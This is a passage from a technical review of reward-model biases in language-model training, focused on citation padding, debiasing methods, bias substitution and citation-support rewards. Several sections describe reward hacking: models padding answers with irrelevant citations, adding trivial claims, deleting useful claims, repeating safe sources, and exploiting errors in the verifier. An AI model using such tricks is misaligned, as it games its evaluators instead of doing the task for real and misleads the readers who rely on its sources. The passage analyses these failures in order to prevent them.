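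They tested the method on a small Llama model with artificial biases. In one task, the model recommended hotels, and features such as the building's age predicted the better hotel in training but the worse one in the test. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 ties chosen at random. In a second task, the better answer usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy there was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. In both tasks, the rule that needed less computation did about as well as the other rule or better.

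The experiments rely on ties that are known to be correct, and Moya and colleagues don't address how to construct reliable ones from ordinary data. This is a serious problem for citations because an editing program may remove a citation that the answer needed and still record a tie. A good reward model will correctly give those two versions very different scores. Selecting the ties with the largest score gaps would then pick out the mislabeled ones, so someone should check the selected ties by hand.

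### Separate heads and penalties

The remaining methods leave the pairs alone and change the model. Zhang and colleagues, adapting an earlier method for length, gave a reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for an unwanted format. The sum of the two has to predict the preference labels. A second term in the loss keeps the quality head uncorrelated with the format and makes the format head follow it:

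loss = −log sigmoid(Δquality + Δformat) + λ × (|corr(quality, count)| − corr(format, count))

Here Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's on each head, count is the number of bold words or list items, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The quality head alone then serves as the reward.

Bold text appears in fewer than 2% of answers, so many training batches contain none and the correlation becomes unstable. Zhang and colleagues solved this by grouping pairs that contain the format and skipping the second term for batches without it. With a λ of 0.1 for bold text, accuracy in the Chat category was 84.2% without this grouping and 98.0% with it. The next table compares filtering to two heads that target both formats. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model chose the formatted version, and the other columns give RewardBench accuracy.

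| Correction | Bold | List | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Filtering | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Two heads, grouped | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

Two heads removed about as much bias as filtering and cost almost no accuracy. The method suits bold text because bold text says little about quality. If quality and citation count have a correlation of 0.3, a quality head can't be uncorrelated with count and also measure quality correctly. Under a simple linear model, with both in standard deviations, the best it can do is

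quality head = quality − 0.3 × count

so of two equally good answers, the one with more citations gets the lower score. Crude balancing of the pairs fails for the same reason, because it also forces an overall association to zero when part of that association is legitimate.

A feature penalty is simpler still. The developer leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each citation. If five irrelevant links raise the score of coffee answer B by 0.20, a penalty of 0.04 per citation removes its lead over A. But the penalty also lowers A's score by 0.16, even though all four of its citations support their claims, while a version of A without citations loses nothing. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, this multiplies the odds of writing the uncited version instead of A by about five. A penalty that starts only after the fourth citation would leave A's score unchanged,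 but the developer would have to know how many claims need a source, and it would still penalize an answer that cites nine good studies. Penalizing only the citations that fail a check avoids both problems but requires a separate score for whether citations support their claims.

### Hiding the feature from the reward model

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) train an encoder that represents each text as two sets of numbers. The first set may vary with a named unwanted feature, but the second must be statistically independent of it. The reward model takes only the second set as input.

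In one experiment, they added "Yes, you are right." to answers so that the phrase usually accompanied correct answers in training, then varied how often it did so in the test. In the worst case, their reward model chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary one and 49% for random scores. In the other experiment, shoe reviews that mentioned color were positive in training and those that mentioned size were negative. Their model's worst-case accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary reward model. But a reward model that used both sets of numbers already reached 55%, so most of that gain seems to come from the new encoder rather than from hiding the unwanted feature. Hiding the feature did reduce a direct measure of bias, from 0.42 to 0.15.

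The guarantee in the title is about what the encoder can recover when the qualities that should count are independent of the named feature. Citation support isn't independent of citation count, so an encoder that satisfied the condition would discard some information about support. Ng and colleagues also prove a version for unnamed biases, which uses several annotators and keeps only what influences all of them. It can't remove a bias that all the annotators share, and a preference for long reference lists could well be one.

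*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edits a finished reward model without retraining it. The researchers use a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features and compare these features on 500 pairs of answers with and without Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. They select the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to the markup and set them to zero whenever the reward model scores an answer. Most of the candidate features were in the first few layers, and one of them responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

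They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which has an easy part, where the correct answer usually has the better formatting, and a hard part, where the wrong one does. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the hard part and fell by 5.1 on the easy part, as expected if formatting mattered less. A reward model that ignored formatting should do about equally well on both parts, if nothing else distinguishes them, but an average gap of just under 30 points remained, down from 42.

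Choosing the right features for each reward model mattered. When Sun and colleagues applied the features found in one reward model to another, Tulu, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hard part but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easy part. Subtracting the average difference in activations, without a sparse autoencoder, reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%, close to guessing.

The same procedure could probably find features that respond to bracketed numbers or links, since those are also surface marks. Suppressing these features would be reasonable if the bias concerned only how citations look. But if the reward model favors responses with more citations, suppressing them would make it less able to detect citations, and therefore less able to detect when one is missing or has no entry in the reference list.

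### When removing one bias strengthens another

Every correction so far targets chosen features, and a model trained on the corrected reward may exploit another one. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this with a length penalty. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused both changes.

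The researchers interpret this as optimization moving from length to confidence. A simpler explanation is that hedges take up words, so a model that has to be brief drops them, whether or not the reward model rewards confidence. The researchers also set the size of the penalty in advance instead of matching it to a measured length bias, so it may have been too large. Asking the starting model for shorter answers, without training it, would help separate these explanations. Whichever is right, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the run a success.

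A short calculation shows when this could happen with citations. Suppose the reward is b × count + a × tone, where tone measures how scholarly the wording sounds. Both features are in standard deviations, and they have a correlation of ρ among the starting model's answers to a question. If both are normally distributed, training at the optimum shifts average tone by

(a + ρ × b) / t

where t is the KL coefficient. With a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and t = 0.1, a correlation of 0.3 gives a shift of 1.6 standard deviations. A penalty that exactly cancels b reduces it to 1.0, so correcting the citation bias also makes the tone less scholarly. With a correlation of −0.3, the shift grows from 0.4 to 1.0. That could happen if the model tends to back up a claim either with a citation or with a phrase like "studies consistently show". Penalizing citations would then produce more of those phrases, which are worse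 than citations because readers can't check them.

The same formula applies to length. Heavily cited answers are usually longer, so penalizing citations should normally shorten answers. If answers have a size limit, the penalty could lengthen them, because text would replace the missing citations.

Tone or length can also become a proxy for citation count when the reward model is retrained. If a developer strips all citations from the answers but keeps the biased labels, the reward model is still trained to prefer the answers that had more citations, so it puts more weight on features that correlate with citation count. If tone and citation count have a correlation of 0.3 in the preference data, the weight on tone rises from 0.1 to about 0.16. Correcting the labels avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer correcting the data where that is affordable.

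A penalty's effect depends on the correlation in the starting model's answers, which an audit of the preference data doesn't measure. More generally, the researchers prove that the same correction can have different effects on different starting models, even when the audit data and reward are the same. It can improve answers without side effects, improve them while strengthening another bias, replace one bias with another, or remove something valuable. No score computed from the audit data alone can distinguish these outcomes, even if the data include the true quality of every audited answer.

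They also surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five reduced the quality of answers in at least one setting, while twelve others improved it but didn't report what happened to all the other relevant features. This doesn't show that most of the corrections failed. A correlation between features also doesn't make substitution inevitable. In the training experiment, a length penalty made no significant difference to flattery. An increase might have been expected, because in a separate set of 14,375 answers about personal conflicts, those that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter.

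#### Tests on the trained model

The developer should therefore train the same starting model twice, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, and compare the answers. To use less compute, the developer can instead sample 16 answers to each question and keep the one that each reward model scores highest. The table lists what to measure.

| Measure | Warning sign after the correction |
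|---|---|
| Irrelevant citations per answer | Does not fall |
| Share of claims with a supporting source | Falls |
| Length, excluding citations | Rises |
| Scholarly wording and unsourced phrases such as "research shows" | Rises |
| Stated confidence, compared with accuracy | Rises without a gain in accuracy |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions | Falls |

Correlations between reward and citation count should be calculated separately for each question, because training and sampling choose among answers to the same question. *Reward Bias Substitution* re-examines a published correction that reduced the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on one benchmark. Among answers to the same question, the correction had overcorrected for four of the five reward models, making the correlation negative.

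The two reward models' scores also need to be on comparable scales. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient, so a correction that shrinks all the scores will reduce padding because the model learns less of everything. Comparing the two trained models at the same distance from the starting model removes this effect. The researchers also recommend repeating the test with a second starting model from a different family.

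### A correction set for the nine-citation answer

The coffee question can show what a small set of added pairs might look like. Answer A makes four claims with four supporting citations, and answer B adds five irrelevant citations. Every version below makes the same four claims, and the wording changes only in the last two pairs.

| First version | Second version | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
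| A | B | A wins | The five extra links waste the reader's time and suggest support that isn't there |
| A | No citations | A wins | Readers need sources to check the claims |
| A | A plus five supporting studies | The second wins | More good evidence is useful on a health question |
| No citations | Four irrelevant citations | The first wins | False support is worse than none |
| B | A plus five supporting studies | The second wins | Both have nine citations, so only support can decide |
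| A | A with every citation repeated | Tie | Repetition adds no support |
| A | The same claims in more words | Tie | Length should not replace count |
| A | The same claims in scholarly wording | Tie | Tone should not replace count |

A reward model cannot predict the winners in this set by counting citations. The winner has five fewer citations than the loser in the first pair, four more in the second, five more in the third, and four fewer in the fourth. These differences sum to zero, so if the reward model could use only citation count, the loss would be lowest with a coefficient of zero. The same is true of diversity if every added citation leads to a different page. Without the second and third pairs, the reward model would learn that fewer citations are better. If the developer decides that citations beyond one per claim have no value even when they support it, the first and third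 pairs should both become ties.

What a reward model learns from the set depends on whether its prompt includes the cited pages. If the pages are missing and their titles provide no clues, the first and third pairs cancel out and act like a tie, as do the second and fourth, so the reward model learns to give citations no credit.

If all the pairs came from the coffee question, the reward model would learn mostly about coffee. A hundred questions would yield 800 pairs, about as many as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used for each feature. The pairs should vary in the number of citations added and in their placement and format. Some should use requests that need no sources, such as a request for a poem, with the uncited version preferred. The pairs with supporting studies take the most work, because someone has to find and read the studies. Even 100 one-sided pairs can offset a mild bias in 1,000,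 so the developer should add the set in small batches and repeat the audit after each. The audit should use separate questions, or it will partly measure memorization of the corrections.

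## Scoring citation support separately from preference

Developers can reward good citations even when the reward model has no access to the cited pages. They can leave citation support out of the preference label, so that the preference score covers only the text, and use a second score to measure directly whether the cited pages support the text.

A developer can compute the second score much as Miroyan and colleagues labeled citations for Search Arena, by splitting the answer into claims and having a model judge check each claim against the pages cited for it. The result then becomes part of the reward.

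### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support their claims. Citation recall, labelled "coverage" on the labelling form, is the share of claims needing a source that have a supporting citation. Coffee answer A has four claims and four citations, one supporting each claim, so its precision and recall are both 100%. Answer B also has 100% recall, but only four of its nine citations support their claims, so its precision is 4/9, or 44%.

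The two figures are often combined into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A scores 1 and B scores 0.62. If A had no citations, its recall would be zero and its precision would be undefined, so the developer would have to choose a score for it, and zero is the obvious choice.

Some claims need two sources because each supports only half the claim. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) handle this by first checking whether the passages cited for a sentence together support it. If they do, a citation counts towards precision when its passage supports the sentence alone, or when the other passages don't support the sentence without it. B's link about bean prices fails both tests.

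### Which claims need a source

Recall also depends on which claims need a citation. If the judge treats one of the four coffee claims as common knowledge, an answer that leaves only that claim uncited still has a recall of 100%. Unlike support, whether a claim needs a citation is partly a matter of preference, and models' judgments on it don't always match people's.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences should have a citation. They took 6,000 sentences that editors had tagged with a problem, such as vague wording or a medical claim without a source, sorted them into eight categories, and paired sentences from different categories. Removing pairs with broken text left 2,596 judgments. People chose medical sentences most often, in 57% to 76% of pairs depending on the other category.

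Eleven language models judged the same pairs. DeepSeek agreed with people most often, on 62.7% of pairs, followed by Qwen Max on 62.4%. GPT-5 agreed on 61.2% and Llama 1B on 50%, which is no better than guessing. These figures may understate how well the models did, because only one person judged each pair and nobody knows how often two people would have agreed.

The differences between kinds of sentence are more useful to a developer. The table shows what percentage of the time people and selected models chose each kind.

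| Kind of sentence | People | Llama 70B | GPT-5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "citation needed" by editors | 58.7 | 74.8 | 68.6 | 64.5 |
| Contains a number | 61.9 | 57.7 | 61.6 | 48.0 |
| Contains a person's name | 51.7 | 41.3 | 48.5 | 43.9 |

Ando and Harada suggest that models learned the first preference from Wikipedia, where the "citation needed" tag is common. The second preference matters more for a reward because, if a judge like Mistral Small decides which claims need sources, a model could leave statistics uncited without lowering its recall much.

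They then trained five models with DPO on about half of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Agreement with people rose by an average of 5.8% relative to each model's starting level. Llama 1B gained 11.8%, which would take it from 50% to about 56%, and Mistral Large gained 9.7%. Llama 70B and Mistral Small fell by 1.6% and 0.2%, but with 1,288 test pairs, both falls could be due to chance. Training can bring some models closer to people's views. But a choice between two sentences shows only which one needs a source more, not whether either needs one, so the developer still has to set a cut-off.

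### Combining support with preference

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

total = preference score + w × F1

If the preference reward model still scores B 0.20 points higher than A, and A's F1 is 0.38 higher than B's, A has the higher total whenever the weight w on F1 is above 0.52. With w = 1, A leads by about 0.18, and training with a KL coefficient of 0.1 would multiply the odds of writing A instead of B by about six.

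The weight has less to correct if annotators compare answers with the citations hidden and the developer also removes citations before the reward model scores a new answer. The citations themselves then can't affect the preference score, although the scholarly wording that often accompanies them may still raise it.

The alternative is a threshold, where an answer gets its preference score only if its precision and recall are both at least, say, 90%, and otherwise gets a fixed low score. A passes and B fails, however much annotators like B. Unlike a weighted sum, a threshold prevents a model from making up for poor sources with pleasant writing. But an answer with 80% support scores no higher than one with none. Early in training, every answer sampled for a question may fail, and equal scores within a group give GRPO no training signal. A developer could start with a weighted sum and add the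 threshold once most answers come close to meeting it.

A model can exploit either method without finding better evidence:

- **Trivial claims.** An answer makes four claims and has sources for two, so its recall is 50%. Adding four easy claims with sources, such as "coffee contains caffeine", raises recall to 75%. Under a 90% threshold, an answer with ten claims can leave one unsupported. If it adds ten trivial claims, it can leave two unsupported.
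- **Fewer claims.** An answer with three supported claims and one uncited claim has an F1 of 0.86. Deleting the uncited claim raises this to 1. With w = 1, deletion pays whenever the claim adds less than 0.14 to the preference score, even if it was the most useful sentence in the answer.
- **One safe source.** If B repeats each of its four good citations, it has eight supporting citations out of 13, and its precision rises from 44% to 62%, although all five irrelevant links remain. A model can also take every claim from a single review article, which gives perfect precision and recall but a diversity of 0 bits.

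Counting each claim-source pair only once stops the repetition. The other tricks are harder to prevent, because the best answer is sometimes short or based on a single good review. The preference score has to penalize missing content, which it will do only if annotators notice what an answer left out. A list of points that a good answer must cover is more reliable, but someone has to write one for every question.

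### Systems trained on support

Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions from five retrieved passages. They first fine-tuned it on ChatGPT's cited answers. Then they used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several continuations and trains on the best, followed by PPO. The reward added 0.2 for each key fact in the answer, each supported sentence and each useful citation, and subtracted 0.2 for each failure. In PPO, the model received each reward at the relevant point in the text, such as the closing bracket of a citation, instead of receiving the total at the end.

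On ELI5, a set of mostly "how" and "why" questions, citation precision rose from 45.7% to 60.2% and recall from 49.7% to 60.9%. With a single reward for the whole answer, precision reached only 50.6%. The share of key facts in the answers barely changed. The gains may be somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same automatic measures for rewards and evaluation, so the model could also have learned to exploit errors in those measures.

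They also trained versions with only part of the reward. Removing the two citation terms lowered recall on ELI5 from 61.3% to 41.1%. Removing the term for key facts raised citation scores slightly on ELI5, but on questions whose answers are lists, the model found 12.6% of the correct items instead of 17.5%. So rewarding support alone can reduce content, as we would expect from the deletion trick, although the loss was small on the other two datasets.

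On ExpertQA, a dataset the model had not trained on, the share of supported sentences rose from 51% to 66%, while the total number of sentences fell by 14%. Together, these figures suggest that the number of supported sentences grew by about a tenth, so the model did more than delete sentences it couldn't support.

DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter research agent, combines a support reward with a list of points to cover. Shao and colleagues have GPT-4.1 write criteria, called rubrics, for each question, using retrieved documents and the model's own sampled answers. During training, GPT-4.1 adds new criteria and the program keeps those that best separate the current answers. Some criteria penalize bad behavior, such as copying sources word for word. Another model rates the answer on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the weighted average becomes the main reward. The prompt for this rating contains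 no cited pages, so a separate citation reward checks support:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 per claim + 0.4 × share of citations that point to a retrieved source

Each claim's recall is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. "Precision" here means only that the cited text, taken together, is relevant to the claim. An uncited claim gets full marks if the judge decides it needs no citation.

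The next table shows how these details matter for padding by applying both rewards to versions of the coffee answer. It omits the term for key facts, which is the same for every version. It assumes that each sentence makes one claim, the judge makes no mistakes, and extra citations are attached to claims that already have a supporting source.

| Version | Precision | Recall | Summed ±0.2 reward | DR Tulu citation reward |
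|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, four supporting citations | 100% | 100% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| B, five irrelevant citations added | 44% | 100% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| A plus five supporting studies | 100% | 100% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| No citations | undefined | 0% | −0.8 | 0 |
| Four irrelevant citations | 0% | 0% | −1.6 | 0.4 |

DR Tulu's citation reward doesn't distinguish A from B, because the supporting page makes the combined evidence relevant. It also gives four irrelevant citations 0.4 points more than no citations, as long as they point to pages the agent retrieved, though the rubrics may penalize such padding. The summed reward ranks the versions sensibly, but it rises with every additional supported sentence and citation. Huang and colleagues limited answer length, and a developer who uses a sum without such a limit should expect longer answers.

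DR Tulu's citations improved during reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of scientific questions, citation precision rose by 25.2 points and recall by 20.0, as scored by a judge from a different company than the training judge. It isn't clear how much the citation reward contributed. When Shao and colleagues continued one training run with and without it, performance was comparable, and they credit the rubrics for the gains. They also switched the reward off after 650 of 4,000 steps, because it had stopped helping and its many model calls slowed training. But they switched it back on for the last 650 steps after citation performance dropped, which suggests rubrics alone may not maintain good citations over a long run.

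*Chaining the Evidence* also uses citation-aware rubrics, and its check that the evidence is connected prevents a trick that separate support scores would miss.

#### Rewarding the right source without checking support

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid judging support in *AttriCite*. They hide the only citation in a passage from a computer science paper and have a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters search for the missing paper. The reward is 1 if the model picks the paper that the original author cited and 0 otherwise. The model must pick exactly one of the papers it has retrieved, so it can't invent a citation or pad its answer with extra ones.

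Training on 350 passages with GRPO raised accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages from later papers. Submitting the first search result for a simple query scored 35.5%, and Gemma 4 31B scored 72.0% without this training. The test is somewhat easier than real use because Choi and colleagues kept only passages whose target appeared near the top of at least one search.

This reward is easy to compute and mostly free of judge error, but it only measures whether the model picks the paper the author cited. The model gets no reward for a different paper that supports the passage equally well, and it gets full reward for the author's choice even if that paper doesn't support the claim. Authors may also cite famous papers out of habit, and the model would learn to do the same. Choi and colleagues present the task as a first stage, to be followed by a support check.

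### When the verifier is wrong

The main objection to a support reward is that it replaces the errors of annotators with those of the verifier, the system that checks citations. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of supporting citations and 20% of non-supporting ones. A's measured precision is then 90%, and B's is (4 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.2) / 9, or 51%. The gap shrinks from 56 points to 39, but A still leads, and a larger weight on the support reward can compensate for the smaller gap.

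Verifier errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. If the verifier accepts 5% of pages on unrelated subjects but 40% of pages that discuss coffee and diabetes without supporting the claim, the second kind of bad citation is rewarded eight times as often. Training will favor it, so the verifier's overall error rate will rise even though the verifier hasn't changed. In Zhou's experiment with mathematics problems, this went far enough that the judge's approval rose without any gain in accuracy.

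Naboulsi found that a plausible way to verify citations worked poorly. His first check looked up each citation in five databases of papers and court cases. It agreed with blind human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish an invented source from a real one missing from the databases. If used as a reward, it would have favored well-indexed papers over obscure ones. It also didn't test whether a real source supported the claim.

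He therefore had the web-searching judge review the 31,980 citations that the databases had not confirmed. Errors remained among the confirmed ones. After he had 6,852 doubtful cases judged again, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 57% to 74% for post-trained models asked to cite sources. The searching judge tended to label real works as invented when its search tool worked badly, so a reward based on it could change during training without anyone changing the code. The human labels came from one person, so their reliability is unknown.

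#### Checking research agents

The errors are harder to avoid with agents that read many web pages. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for the reports these agents write. A program extracts each sentence with its citations, and a second step fetches the cited pages. The verifier then checks whether the link works, whether the page is relevant, and whether it supports the facts in the sentence. The researchers calibrated the last check by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand.

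Across the 11 closed models tested, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% passed the fact check. GPT-5.4 scored 100%, 94% and 48% on these three measures. Rewarding working links or relevant pages would therefore improve these models little, and DR Tulu's "precision" metric would not detect most of their failures.

More searching lowered the models' fact-check scores. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the score fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload.

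The verifier may account for part of the decline. It compares a sentence with one cited page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines two sources can fail against both. Agents that read more pages probably write more such sentences. The program also assigns a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even those it was never meant to support. These rules could make a careful synthesis score lower than a string of sentences copied from single pages, and using the score as a reward would then push a model towards copying. The study has 130 questions, but each model appears to have answered only 30, since the published success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth.

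A verifier's errors don't make a support reward worse than a preference label from someone who never opened the sources, but the developer should measure them separately for unrelated pages, related pages that don't support the claim, and sentences with several sources. The check has to continue during training, because the model will produce more of whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. If 10% of accepted citations are wrong, hand-checking 200 from the current model estimates that rate with a standard error of about two percentage points, which is precise enough to notice if the rate doubles.
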